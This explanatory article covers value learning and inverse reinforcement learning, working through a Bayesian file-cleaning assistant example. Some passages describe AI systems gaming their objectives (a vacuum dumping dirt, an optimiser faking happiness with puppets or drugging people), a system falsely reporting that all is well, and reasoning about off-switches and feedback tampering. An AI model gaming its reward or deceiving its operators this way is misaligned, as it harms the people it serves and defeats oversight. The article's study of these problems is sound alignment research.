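# Inferring Human Preferences Instead of Hard-Coding Objectives

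## From written objectives to inferred ones

In preference inference, or value learning, an AI system estimates what people want from what they do and say. In the usual method, programmers write the system's objective themselves and the system looks for the actions that score highest on it. Preference inference has roots in control theory and economics. AI researchers took it up around 2000, largely to teach machines skills by example, and from about 2011 some proposed it as a way to keep very capable machines in line with human wishes.

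A system's operator is the person or group whose wishes it should serve. A reward function gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. A hard-coded objective is a reward function that programmers fix in advance and that nothing the system later observes can change.

### How written objectives go wrong

Designers who want a clean floor might reward a robot vacuum cleaner for the amount of dirt it picks up. If the robot can also empty its dust container, it scores highest by endlessly dumping the dirt back on the floor and collecting it again. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) takes this example from a textbook by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Peter Norvig. The paper also gives the fix, which is to reward the robot for the cleanliness of the floor instead of the dirt collected.

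The robot's search works, its code may be free of bugs, and a mathematician could prove that it meets its specification. Such a proof shows that the robot's behaviour will satisfy certain requirements if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, but here the requirements themselves are wrong. Russell and colleagues point out that another proof can't straightforwardly catch this error, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" to check the requirements against.

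The vacuum cleaner's designers could fix their error in a minute, but Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, described a general version that is harder to fix. When the state of the world depends on n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, a system that optimises the objective will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. Sacrificing a variable outside the objective doesn't lower the system's score, so the system will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in a variable that counts. For example, a disk-cleaning program scored only on free space will delete ten years of tax records to recover a few megabytes.

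Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, compares this with a theorem of linear programming that the maximum of an objective lies at a corner of the permitted region. Russell's qualifier "often" still matters, because a neglected variable that does not trade off against the rewarded ones can stay where it was, and a system that searches less hard will push variables less far. Soares calls limited optimisation a promising avenue for research.

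Designers could try to patch the objective each time a bad plan turns up. Soares thinks this neither feasible nor safe, and his example is a proposal that Bill Hibbard made in 2001: train a recogniser to detect positive emotion in faces, voices and posture, then have an intelligent system bring about as much of it as possible. The best plan is to manufacture huge numbers of cheap puppets that trigger the recogniser. If the designers insist on real humans, the system drugs them. If they forbid drugs, it goes to work directly on the pleasure centres of the brain. Each rule closes one route while the system goes on maximising the same count. (Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw.)

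That example is hypothetical, but Soares also cites a laboratory experiment. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a genetic algorithm whose task was to evolve an oscillating circuit. It turned the circuit board's printed tracks into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. On an abstract model of the board with every feature the designers thought relevant, the algorithm would have produced a standalone oscillator.

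Russell and colleagues show how hard it is to write the objective out in full by asking the reader to imagine a utility function that covers an entire body of law. Even a literal version was far beyond the methods of 2015. It would also have worked badly, and still would, because legislators write for readers who will apply the text flexibly and who already share the background values. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell adds that people "know" their preferences only in the sense that they act on them, much as English speakers can tell "cat" from "cut" without being able to write down the acoustic rule.

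Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student of Russell's, argued in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018) that any objective programmers can write down directly will probably only be correlated with what they want. He appealed to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody makes it the target. He also blamed the standard mathematics of AI, which assumes that the objective is supplied from outside. This assumption was useful, but it hid the difficulty of getting the objective right.

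### Inference in place of a fixed objective

To let a system infer the objective, designers list several candidates, which are reward functions the operator might have, and give each a starting probability, called the prior. They also write a human model, which gives the probability that a person will make each choice, given what the person wants. When the system observes a choice, it uses Bayes' rule to update the prior. It then takes the action with the highest expected value under the updated probabilities, called the posterior.

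For a candidate R and an observed choice a, Bayes' rule reads:

P(R | a) = P(a | R) × P(R) / Σ P(a | R′) × P(R′)

The sum runs over all candidates R′. A candidate gains probability when the observed choice was more likely under it than under the other candidates taken together.

The term P(a | R) comes from the human model. A common choice is the Boltzmann choice rule:

P(a | R) = exp(β × R(a)) / Σ exp(β × R(a′))

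This time the sum runs over all the options a′ available to the person. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, every option is equally likely, whatever the person wants. As β grows, the person picks the best option almost every time. At values in between, people usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes, and small mistakes are more common than large ones.

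A model of a person can include beliefs as well as wishes. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe the can holds it. His behaviour fits both explanations, but if the system already has information that Ben hates anchovies, it can give more weight to the possibility that he took the can by mistake.

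### A worked example: the file-cleaning assistant

An assistant program has to clean up a folder of old files. It can delete the folder, archive it or leave it alone. Its designers think the operator is one of two kinds. A "space" operator wants room on the disk and values deleting at 2, archiving at 1 and leaving at 0. A "records" operator may need the files again, so they value deleting at −4 but the other two options the same. The designers have no idea which kind the operator is, so they use a 50/50 prior, and they set β to 1.

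With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule divides the exponential of each value by the sum of the exponentials for that operator. The sums are 11.107 for "space" and 3.737 for "records".

| | Delete | Archive | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Space": value | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| "Space": exp(value) | 7.389 | 2.718 | 1.000 |
| "Space": probability of choice | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| "Records": value | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| "Records": exp(value) | 0.018 | 2.718 | 1.000 |
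| "Records": probability of choice | 0.005 | 0.727 | 0.268 |

Now the operator deals with one such folder by hand, and archives it. The assistant multiplies each prior by the probability of that choice:

- "space": 0.5 × 0.245 = 0.1224
- "records": 0.5 × 0.727 = 0.3637

The products, calculated from the unrounded probabilities, add up to 0.4861. Dividing 0.3637 by 0.4861 gives "records" a posterior of 0.748, which leaves 0.252 for "space".

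Archiving is evidence for "records" even though both operators value it at 1, because a "space" operator had a better option for the folder and a "records" operator did not. Leaving the folder alone would have shifted the probabilities by the same amount, since either choice is about 2.97 times as likely from a "records" operator. Deleting the folder would have been much stronger evidence and would have raised the probability of "space" to 0.993.

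The assistant would archive the folder both before and after the observation, because archiving has the highest expected value. Before the observation, deleting has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1, compared with 1 for archiving and 0 for leaving the folder alone. The observation lowers the value of deleting to 0.252 × 2 + 0.748 × (−4), or about −2.49, and does not change the other two values. If the programmers had hard-coded the "space" objective, the assistant would have deleted the folder, which is worth 2 to one kind of operator and −4 to the other.

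In standard decision problems, the best plan under an uncertain reward function is the same as the best plan under its average, so somebody could have written the averages −1, 1 and 0 into the program at the start as an ordinary reward function. Russell acknowledges this equivalence and suggests it as one reason why AI researchers neglected uncertainty about rewards for so long. The equivalence fails once the environment can supply more information about the true reward. The assistant can update its probabilities after watching the operator deal with a second folder, or after asking, but a fixed table of averages cannot change with the answer. Designers therefore gain from keeping the probabilities only if there is more evidence to come.

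### What people still write by hand

People still have to specify quite a lot by hand when a system infers its objective. In the example, they chose the two candidates and all six values, the 50/50 prior, the choice rule and the β of 1. They also decided that archiving a folder counts as evidence, and that the assistant should maximise expected value. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), the best-known early statement of the approach as a safety proposal, describes "value learners" that can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, provided that people tell them what counts as evidence about it. A utility function, like a reward function, is a numerical scale of how desirable things are.

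According to Soares, if a system builds its own model of the world, its designers would also have to mark by hand which part of that model is "the operator" and write explicit rules for inferring the operator's preferences from it.

The objective of serving the operator's reward function, whatever it turns out to be, also stays fixed. Russell explains that the system should not adopt the wishes it infers as its own. A household robot that watches its owner every morning will learn that the owner wants coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee itself. With this approach, designers write down how a machine can find out what people want, instead of writing down the wants themselves. This helps to the extent that the method of finding out is easier to write correctly.

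### How the proposal developed

The mathematical problem is older than its use in AI safety. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), Rudolf Kalman posed it for control systems in 1964 as the problem of finding the objective for which a given controller's behaviour is optimal. The decision theorists Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot took a different approach, developing a theory of "adaptive utility" for people who are unsure of their own preferences, though Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, reports that it had received little attention since.

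*Utilities as Random Variables*, a paper from 2000, is closer to the file-cleaning assistant. It treats a person's utility for an outcome as a random variable and learns its distribution from a database of partly elicited utility functions. It assumes that people fall into several coherent groups, of which "space" and "records" are crude examples.

Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 1998 with a three-page conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng treated it fully in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, reversing the usual task of finding good behaviour for a given reward function. Ng and Russell worked with Markov decision processes, the standard model of choice over time, in which each action leads from one state to the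 next with some probability. They characterised all the reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal and derived three algorithms, the last of which needs only a limited sample of observed behaviour.

Unlike the Bayesian method, theirs assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, with no allowance for slips. Because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, they used a rule of thumb to pick the one that best separates that behaviour from worse alternatives, whereas a Bayesian would spread probability over all the functions that fit. They had in mind learning skills from experts and finding out what reward a natural system such as an animal is pursuing, rather than the safety of powerful machines.

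Dewey introduced safety as a reason to infer objectives. He argued that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected rewards, that human goals are different, and that very intelligent agents of this kind would therefore often conflict with people. He proposed instead an agent that is uncertain about its utility function and treats what it observes as evidence about that function. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, compared the idea with the way children learn values.

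Soares wrote his paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group then in Berkeley, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced it as the last of six reports on the institute's agenda. He argued by analogy with image recognition. Nobody can write down what a cat looks like in a video, but programmers can build a system that learns to recognise cats, and perhaps they can do the same for valuable outcomes. He considered inverse reinforcement learning a step towards machines that do what their operators mean, but thought the existing versions were incomplete, partly because people care about more than what they observe. Suppose an operator has a friend who must go into hiding, and the system abandons the friend, reports that all is well and spends the savings on the operator. The operator may prefer the resulting observations but would be appalled by the facts.

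Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote their research priorities document with input from a conference held the same year, and it became the basis of an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. They wrote that stating preferences explicitly "may not be practical" in broad domains, and that inverse reinforcement learning "may offer a viable approach".

In a later paper, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell proposes three principles: the machine's purpose is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and it can learn about them from people's choices. With Hadfield-Menell and others, he turned these principles into what researchers now call assistance games, in which a human and a machine share a reward function that only the human knows. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) presents the principles to general readers as guidance for developers, not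 as rules to code into a machine.

### One task or everything a person values

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have tried to infer objectives of very different scope. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng wanted a machine to learn a task such as driving from an expert. Drivers weigh several things against one another, and it is hard to say exactly how. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the relevant features were already known and that the expert's reward was a weighted sum of them, so the machine had to learn only the weights. The file-cleaning assistant is a smaller problem of the same kind.

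Ambitious value learning, at the other end, aims to learn all of a person's values. According to *What is ambitious value learning?*, studying this problem cleanly requires assuming unlimited computing power and data, including data on how a person would behave in any simulated environment, even with false memories of their life so far. The essay acknowledges that these are very strong assumptions. They set aside practical problems such as a system acting on its estimate of those values before the estimate has settled.

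Amin, Jiang and Singh studied a case in between, where a machine serves one person through a sequence of tasks. Each time the machine surprises the person, the person demonstrates what they would have done. The goal is to keep the number of surprises low.

According to Soares, learning what operators intend may suffice for a concrete goal such as "cure cancer and then await instruction", but may not when operators do not know what they intend, as when they ask for whatever they would want if they had more knowledge and more time to think. Most arguments for the approach's importance concern these open-ended requests, but most of the evidence that it works comes from concrete goals.

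### The benefits its advocates claim

Advocates expect that designers will no longer have to foresee every consideration that matters, since the system can learn from behaviour what nobody thought to write down. A reward function is often much shorter than a full description of how to behave, according to the McGill University slides, and it can apply to situations that the demonstrator never faced. Russell argues that a machine unsure of its operator's wishes has reason to ask questions and let people teach it. It also has reason to leave its off-switch alone, because it expects a person to press the switch only to prevent something unwanted. He argues that such a machine gains nothing by tampering with its feedback, since the feedback is only evidence about the reward and corrupting it leaves the machine worse off. He adds that books and films already contain a vast record of people acting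 and others reacting, and that makers of household robots have a commercial motive to get this right, since a single robot that cooked the family cat would destroy the industry. Advocates also hope that people will have less code to trust, because designers would have to get a learning procedure right instead of the whole content of human wishes.

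## Choosing the candidate objectives and the prior

Bayes' rule can only move probability between candidate objectives that designers have listed. An objective missing from the list has a prior of zero, so no amount of evidence can raise its probability. This is a reason to make the list long, but a longer list usually needs more evidence to narrow down, and evidence takes up the operator's time.

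### Four ways to write a candidate

The simplest candidates are weighted sums of features, like the driving rewards of Abbeel and Ng. Designers of the file-cleaning assistant might name two features, the gigabytes freed and the chance that somebody will need a deleted file, and treat every pair of weights as a candidate. A handful of choices can narrow down two weights considerably. However, a feature that nobody names has a weight of zero in every candidate, so learning the weights doesn't protect it. For example, no pair of weights can represent a court order requiring the operator to keep the folder as it is.

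A neural network learns its own features from raw data, so designers don't have to name them. Reward models, which are trained on human judgements to score a system's outputs, usually take this form. Networks need far more data than a weighted sum, and they learn whatever simple pattern fits the data. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) retell a parable about an army network that learned to separate photographs of Soviet and American tanks. The photographers had taken all the Soviet pictures on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, and the network had learned to detect brightness. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that reward model scores carry over to other contexts, because raters typically judge something narrow, such as how well a response follows its instructions.

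Programs and logical formulas can express preferences about the order of events. In the standard formalism, each reward depends on one state and one action, and the value of a history is the sum of its rewards. Such a reward can't favour keeping a promise unless the state already includes the promise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend reward machines and temporal logics, which keep track of what happened earlier and can therefore express rules such as "Delete a file only after its backup has succeeded."

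This freedom makes the evidence less informative. In an example from the same paper, a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that ranks apples above oranges fits the purchase, but so does one that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to any other. The second function gives no guidance about the next shopping trip. Designers can exclude such functions or give them a tiny prior, but behaviour alone will not always distinguish between the sensible candidates that remain. Rules that must hold forever pose a harder problem. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) cites a 2021 proof by Rajeev Alur and colleagues that no algorithm can reliably learn how to satisfy such rules from samples, because a tiny change in the environment's probabilities can change which behaviour is best.

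Designers can also write candidate objectives as sentences. "Keep anything a court might ask for" covers emails, chat logs and kinds of record that nobody has invented yet. Sentences can also use words such as "helpful", which features capture badly because judging whether an action helped somebody requires working out what that person was trying to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that large language models learn the approximate meaning of such words by imitating human text. They propose using this knowledge inside a more structured model of human choice, partly because of weaknesses in the language models of 2024.

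Objectives written as sentences may need little evidence from the operator, since the language model brings so much background from its training text. That background acts as a prior that nobody wrote down or can easily inspect. A sentence also has to be converted into numbers before the assistant can compare two actions. Spizzirri observes that "be helpful and harmless" only states a conflict, and that something must still decide which side wins in each case.

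### When a candidate loses track of its subject

Candidate objectives refer to things in the world, and a system may change how it represents those things. Soares calls this problem ontology identification. In his example, programmers want a system to make diamond. They label training outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four others, and they hard-code a tool that finds atoms in the system's model of the world. When the system later learns nuclear physics, its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, and the tool finds no atoms in it.

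Every outcome now scores zero under the physics that the system considers nearly certain. Suppose it gives the new physics a probability of 99.9% and the old physics 0.1%. The expected score of any plan is then 0.999 × 0 plus 0.001 times the amount of diamond the plan would yield if atoms were basic, so only the old physics affects which plan scores highest. The system would keep choosing plans suited to the old physics, even though it considers that physics almost certainly wrong.

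Ideally, the system would work out that a nucleus with six protons is what the programmers meant by a carbon atom. Soares suggests that it could use its world-modelling methods to infer what the labels referred to, and attach them again whenever the model improves. In 2015 he thought this needed new ideas, especially about models with several levels of description, because people rarely think about objects atom by atom. The file-cleaning assistant could face a small version of the problem if the company moved to storage that keeps one copy of each file and lets many folders point to it. Deleting a folder might then free no space, and it would be unclear which event should get the value of 2 that a "space" operator puts on deleting.

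Sentences may survive such changes better than hard-coded tools, since people kept using the word "carbon" after physicists found that atoms have smaller parts. But the meanings of words can change too. Spizzirri imagines a system whose designers taught it to obtain consent when consent meant explicit approval. The system later builds such rapport with its users that they approve things they would once have refused. Its training data can't settle whether these approvals count as consent. Spizzirri argues that newer preference data wouldn't help either, because people would express it in the old vocabulary. This seems too strong, since he draws the distinction in ordinary words himself. People could label examples of it once they noticed it, so the difficulty is noticing it in time.

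### Finding the dimensions with no data

Soares's other problem, ambiguity identification, is to notice such gaps before they do harm. Suppose a training set rates happy people highly and suffering people poorly, but nobody thinks to include a low-rated puppet from the Hibbard example because the point seems too obvious. The data then contain no information about whether the happy-looking thing needs a brain. The system should find this dimension and ask about it. But there are endlessly many other dimensions, and Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and asks about brains only long after the programmers have lost interest.

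Taylor and colleagues reviewed the methods available in 2016. A Bayesian classifier would be uncertain about any photograph whose label depended on how much the light level matters, but only if someone had included a variable for that. An active learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data and has a person label an example that those hypotheses classify differently, such as an American tank in sunshine. Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time, as long as the order of the examples carries no information. Taylor and colleagues wanted stronger guarantees than 95% for settings where a single error could be disastrous.

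The method closest to what they wanted was KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008. A KWIK learner answers only when all its plausible hypotheses give the same answer, and otherwise asks a person. Under certain conditions, it asks a limited number of questions and makes no critical errors. One condition is that its initial list of hypotheses includes a correct one. Efficient algorithms existed only for short lists and for weighted sums of a few features. A 2011 version relaxed this condition, but the number of questions it must ask can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for weighted sums.

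None of these methods can distinguish brains from wind patterns unless the system already knows something about people. Soares suspected that a system with a good enough model of humans would already contain the answer and need only a way to use it. Language models are now an obvious source of such knowledge. They can rank likely concerns before the operator answers any questions, though they may rank a concern low if it rarely appears in text.

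### The operator with a legal hold

Suppose somebody sues the operator's company, and the company's lawyers impose a legal hold, which forbids anyone from altering the files. The operator now wants the folder left unchanged, but the assistant still has only two candidate objectives, "space" and "records", with a 50/50 prior and a β of 1. It watches the operator leave three such folders alone.

A "records" operator leaves a folder alone with probability 0.268 and a "space" operator with probability 0.090, so seeing three folders left alone raises the probability of "records" to 0.963. But both candidates value archiving at 1 and leaving at 0, so the expected value of archiving is 1 whatever their probabilities, and the assistant archives the fourth folder. After the operator leaves ten folders alone, the odds favour "records" by about 54,000 to 1, and the assistant still archives.

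A KWIK learner would do no better. At the start its two hypotheses disagree about the best action, so it asks, and the operator tells it to leave the folder alone. If it drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below 5%, the third such answer eliminates "space", and from then on the learner archives without asking.

The posterior misleads here because it only compares the candidates with each other. A predictive check asks instead how probable the evidence was under the whole model, before the assistant had learned anything:

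0.5 × 0.0900³ + 0.5 × 0.2676³ ≈ 0.00995

The model gave three "leave" choices a joint probability of about 1%, compared with 20% for three "archive" choices and 15% for three deletions. Even under "records", the better of the two explanations, the probability of three "leave" choices is only 1.9%.

A low probability isn't alarming in itself. The sequence delete, archive, leave has a probability of only 0.8%, but the six possible orders of those actions have a combined probability of 4.7%. Designers should therefore choose a summary measure in advance, such as the number of folders left alone. Three out of three is the most extreme result on that measure, so the 1% justifies a warning. A threshold of 5% would have triggered the alarm after the second folder, when the probability was 4.0%, but it would also cause more false alarms.

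Taylor and colleagues similarly write that an ideal learner would notice patterns that none of its hypotheses can model well, and would flag its predictions. The flag would not identify the cause, which could be an error in the model of human behavior rather than a missing objective.

### Extra candidates and catch-alls

Designers could have allowed for the legal hold by adding a third candidate, "hold", with a prior of 1%, and splitting the remaining 99% evenly between "space" and "records". "Hold" would assign 0 to leaving the folder alone and −4 to each of the other two options.

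| Folders left alone | "Records", with two candidates | "Hold", with three candidates | Value of archiving, with three candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.748 | 0.052 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.898 | 0.191 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.963 | 0.477 | −1.38 |

Leaving the folder alone is worth 0 in every row, so the assistant switches to leaving it after the third observation. Whether a prior is zero often matters more than its exact size. Here, a prior of 1% was enough because "hold" predicts each of these choices with probability 0.96.

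This works only if somebody thinks of legal holds. A catch-all candidate can stand for everything nobody has thought of. The simplest version gives each of the three options a probability of one third. If the catch-all starts with a prior of 10%, its probability reaches 29% after three folders and passes 50% at the seventh. But under the Boltzmann rule, an operator who values all the options equally would also choose each with equal probability. If the assistant uses those equal values when it calculates expected values, the catch-all adds the same amount to every option, and archiving still has the highest expected value. Designers would need a separate rule, for example that the assistant stops and asks once the catch-all's probability passes 20%.

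The assistant might also derive the missing candidate from other things it knows about the operator. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx notes that he is sure Emmanuel Macron's cousin would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never met the man. He infers it from the cousin's presumed wish to stay healthy. In general, he writes the value of an outcome o as

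V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of the outcome o. Each Impact term is how much o changes the expected value of some further outcome xᵢ, according to the person's beliefs.

Suppose the operator values a court sanction at −50 and no sanction at 0, and believes that moving held files would raise the chance of a sanction from zero to 10%. Archiving is worth 1 in itself, so its full value is 1 + 0.1 × (−50) = −4. The assistant arrives at the figure in "hold" without having seen the operator handle a held folder.

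De Font-Reaulx considers this enough to reject the common claim that human values are irreducibly complex. His method still needs values for the basic outcomes, so somebody must list those outcomes, although perhaps the list would be shorter. He leaves open what a system should do when a person's beliefs are false, as when someone smokes only because he thinks smoking is harmless.

### Whether a utility function is the right object

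De Font-Reaulx suspects that researchers missed this idea because they represent values with utility functions. A utility function can show that a woman values both being vaccinated and not having flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of 94 papers on value alignment, found that most of them never define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in.

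Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want alternatives to the standard utility function, which ranks any two options or declares them equal. Their counterexample is a person choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither and yet not be indifferent. If they were indifferent, adding a small sum of money to one option would make them prefer it, but it doesn't. They cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 in which people showed such gaps in their preferences. One of their suggestions is to represent utilities as intervals. If the utility of archiving were the interval from −4 to 1, archiving would have no fixed rank against leaving the folder alone, which has utility 0.

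Some defend utility functions as a requirement of rationality. According to a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, any agent whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility. One axiom is that the agent can rank every pair of options. Defenders support this axiom with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off. For example, an agent that holds A+ may slightly prefer it to A but be unable to compare either with B. It may then swap A+ for B and B for A, ending up with A when it could have kept A+. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer, following Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, that the agent avoids such losses if it never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down. A defender can reply that an agent which plans ahead in this way acts as though it had arbitrarily filled the gaps in its preferences, so its designers might as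 well fill them at the start.

This exchange is about how a machine should choose, but the candidate objectives are supposed to describe people, and it doesn't show that people's wishes have no gaps. A more practical defence of utility functions is that they are compact approximations that work, and the critics accept much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that every representation trades expressiveness against ease of learning, and that a single numerical reward suits narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to weigh one thing against another. They also accept that keeping a system uncertain about its utility function may prevent some bad incentives. Cleaning up files is usually a narrow task of this kind.

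For assistants with a broad remit, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with the norms of an assistant's role as the target. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) objects that the norms of a role can also conflict with no way to rank them. Its objection applies to data collection too. Surveys could offer an "incommensurable" button, but this would help only if people could distinguish incommensurability from indifference and uncertainty.

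Spizzirri directs a similar objection at inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games. A system that is uncertain which of several candidate utility functions a person has can't represent the possibility that the person has none. Spizzirri, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, thinks that people in fact have none. He also argues that choices can't reveal what ought to matter, because the same choice may come from a deep commitment, a whim or a misreading of the options. He regards the assumption that a utility function lies behind people's choices as a moral commitment presented as a modelling decision.

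The usual technical response is to score each value separately and keep every option that no other option beats on all of them. Spizzirri replies that the system must still pick one of these options, whether by applying hidden weights, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person. He dismisses asking because it does not scale. That is true of asking about every decision, but asking only when the values conflict might scale if conflicts are rare enough.

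Spizzirri objects mainly to objectives that nobody can revise while the system runs. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises another problem with them. People form some of their preferences while using a system, so a fixed list may describe wishes that the operator no longer has, and a system scored on satisfied preferences can do well by changing what people want. A predictive check that sends designers back to their list partly answers his objection, though Spizzirri would say that each revised list is fixed again. He would prefer a system that revises its own moral concepts through continuing contact with people. Nobody has built one, and he says it is an open question whether anybody can. He accepts fixed objectives for bounded tools under outside monitoring.

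### Several operators

If a "space" operator and a "records" operator share the folder, adding their values gives −2 for deleting, 2 for archiving and 0 for leaving. These totals are twice the averages that the assistant computed for one operator of unknown kind. The assistant can ask a single operator which kind they are, but asking two operators who disagree won't resolve their disagreement. Adding values also rewards exaggeration. If the "space" operator claims that deleting is worth 7, the total for deleting rises to 3 and beats archiving.

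*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns one reward for each value, shared by everybody, and sorts people into groups that weigh those values differently. It trains a separate policy for each group instead of using a single total for everyone. Because everyone's answers are used to learn the shared rewards, the method needs less evidence. Separate policies don't settle cases where two groups need a single decision, such as how to handle a folder they share. The method also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ only over its importance, and the experiments use synthetic environments.

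Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by each system agree on norms for it, partly because a sum of stated preferences may not reflect either welfare or what is acceptable. In an office, one such norm could be that nobody touches a folder under legal hold, even if the summed preferences favor it. The workshop paper *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects aggregated preferences, but on the ground that even coherent and legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. It proposes a minimum standard based on what people say they want from an AI system when they reflect, such as accuracy rather than flattery.

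## Modelling how people reveal what they want

The assistant failed in the legal hold case because nobody had listed the right objective. An assistant with a complete list can still go wrong if it misreads what people do. The probability of a choice under each candidate objective depends on the person's options, what they believed and how carefully they chose. One operator may delete a folder by hand, another may pick "delete" from a dialog box with two buttons, and a third may watch the assistant delete the folder and not object. The result is the same, but each operator turned down different alternatives, so each case needs its own human model.

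### One formula for many kinds of evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a single formula covers most of the evidence that researchers had used by then. For each kind of evidence, designers have to decide what options the person had and what machine behaviour each option stands for. The paper calls the second part the grounding and writes it ψ (psi):

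P(c | R) = exp(β × R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × R(ψ(c′)))

This is the Boltzmann rule with ψ added. The formula needs ψ because a reward function scores a machine's behaviour and can't directly score a sentence or a push on a robot's arm. If an option could lead to several behaviours, R(ψ(c)) is their average reward.

The table applies the formula to the file-cleaning assistant, with the usual 50/50 prior and β = 1.

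| What the operator does | Options | Probability of "space" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the folder by hand | Delete, archive, leave | 0.993 |
| Picks "delete" when shown two buttons | Delete, archive | 0.991 |
| Picks "archive" when shown two buttons | Archive, leave | 0.500 |
| Stops the assistant as it starts to delete | Stop (folder stays), do nothing (folder goes) | 0.108 |
| Lets the assistant delete | Stop (folder stays), do nothing (folder goes) | 0.980 |

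The third row carries no information because both kinds of operator value archiving at 1 and leaving at 0. The operator sees every option in a comparison like this one, but in a demonstration, such as the deletion by hand, the options are everything the person could have done, and nobody writes them down. Demonstrations are therefore more informative. In a small navigation example by Jeon and colleagues, a comparison between two routes that both reach the goal gives no evidence about whether the goal matters, whereas a demonstration is also evidence against rewards under which the person would have gone somewhere else.

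Unwritten options are also easier to get wrong. The last row of the table applies only if the operator was watching and could have pressed stop. If the operator looks at the screen only half the time, a "records" operator lets the deletion go ahead with probability 0.509 instead of 0.018, and the assistant's estimate from silence should be 0.649 instead of 0.980.

Corrections need a more elaborate grounding. When a person pushes a robot arm away from a table, the options are all the pushes they could have given, and designers must decide how much of the arm's path each push is meant to change. One method bends the rest of the path smoothly around the new point, keeps both ends fixed, and treats the person as preferring the whole altered path. The same question would arise for the file-cleaning assistant if the operator moved one of the two hundred files it had sorted. The operator may have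 objected to how it handled that file, that type of file, or everything from that year.

The simplest way to ground an instruction in behaviour is to treat every behaviour that fits the words as equally likely. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could then obey by standing still. The formula avoids this because it compares the sentence with others the person might have said, and somebody who wanted the robot to stand still would probably have said so. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning. It works well only if the designers list the relevant alternative sentences.

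Experiments with human trainers found that people reward a machine for doing better than they expected. Jeon and colleagues therefore interpret praise and blame by comparing the machine's behaviour with what the trainer expected, instead of treating praise as a score. They also cite work by Rohin Shah and others on inferring preferences from the state of a room. If a carpet lies across the shortest path and nobody has walked on it, people must have gone round it on purpose.

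To combine several pieces of evidence, the system multiplies their probabilities, each calculated with its own β. This is valid only if the choices are independent once the reward is known. In the legal-hold example, counting the ten folders left alone as separate choices gave odds of about 54,000 to 1 for "records" over "space". If the operator had selected all ten and made one decision about them, the odds should have been about 3 to 1.

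Jeon and colleagues tested demonstrations and comparisons together in simulated grids, with ten queries for each of 50 true reward functions. The system learned most from demonstrations at the start, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. The simulated people never made mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how the two kinds of evidence compare when people make them.

### Where β comes from

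The paper also gives a reason for using the Boltzmann rule. Suppose designers know only the average amount by which a person's choices fall short of the best option, in the spirit of Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for what is good enough. The Boltzmann distribution then has maximum entropy, meaning that it adds no further assumptions, and β falls as the average shortfall grows. In the file example, with β = 1, a "space" operator loses about 0.42 per folder compared with always choosing the best option, and a "records" operator loses about 0.29.

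That argument supports the rule when designers know nothing else about a person's mistakes. But psychologists know a good deal about such mistakes, and much of what they know concerns errors that tend to go in one direction.

### A hand-written reward as evidence

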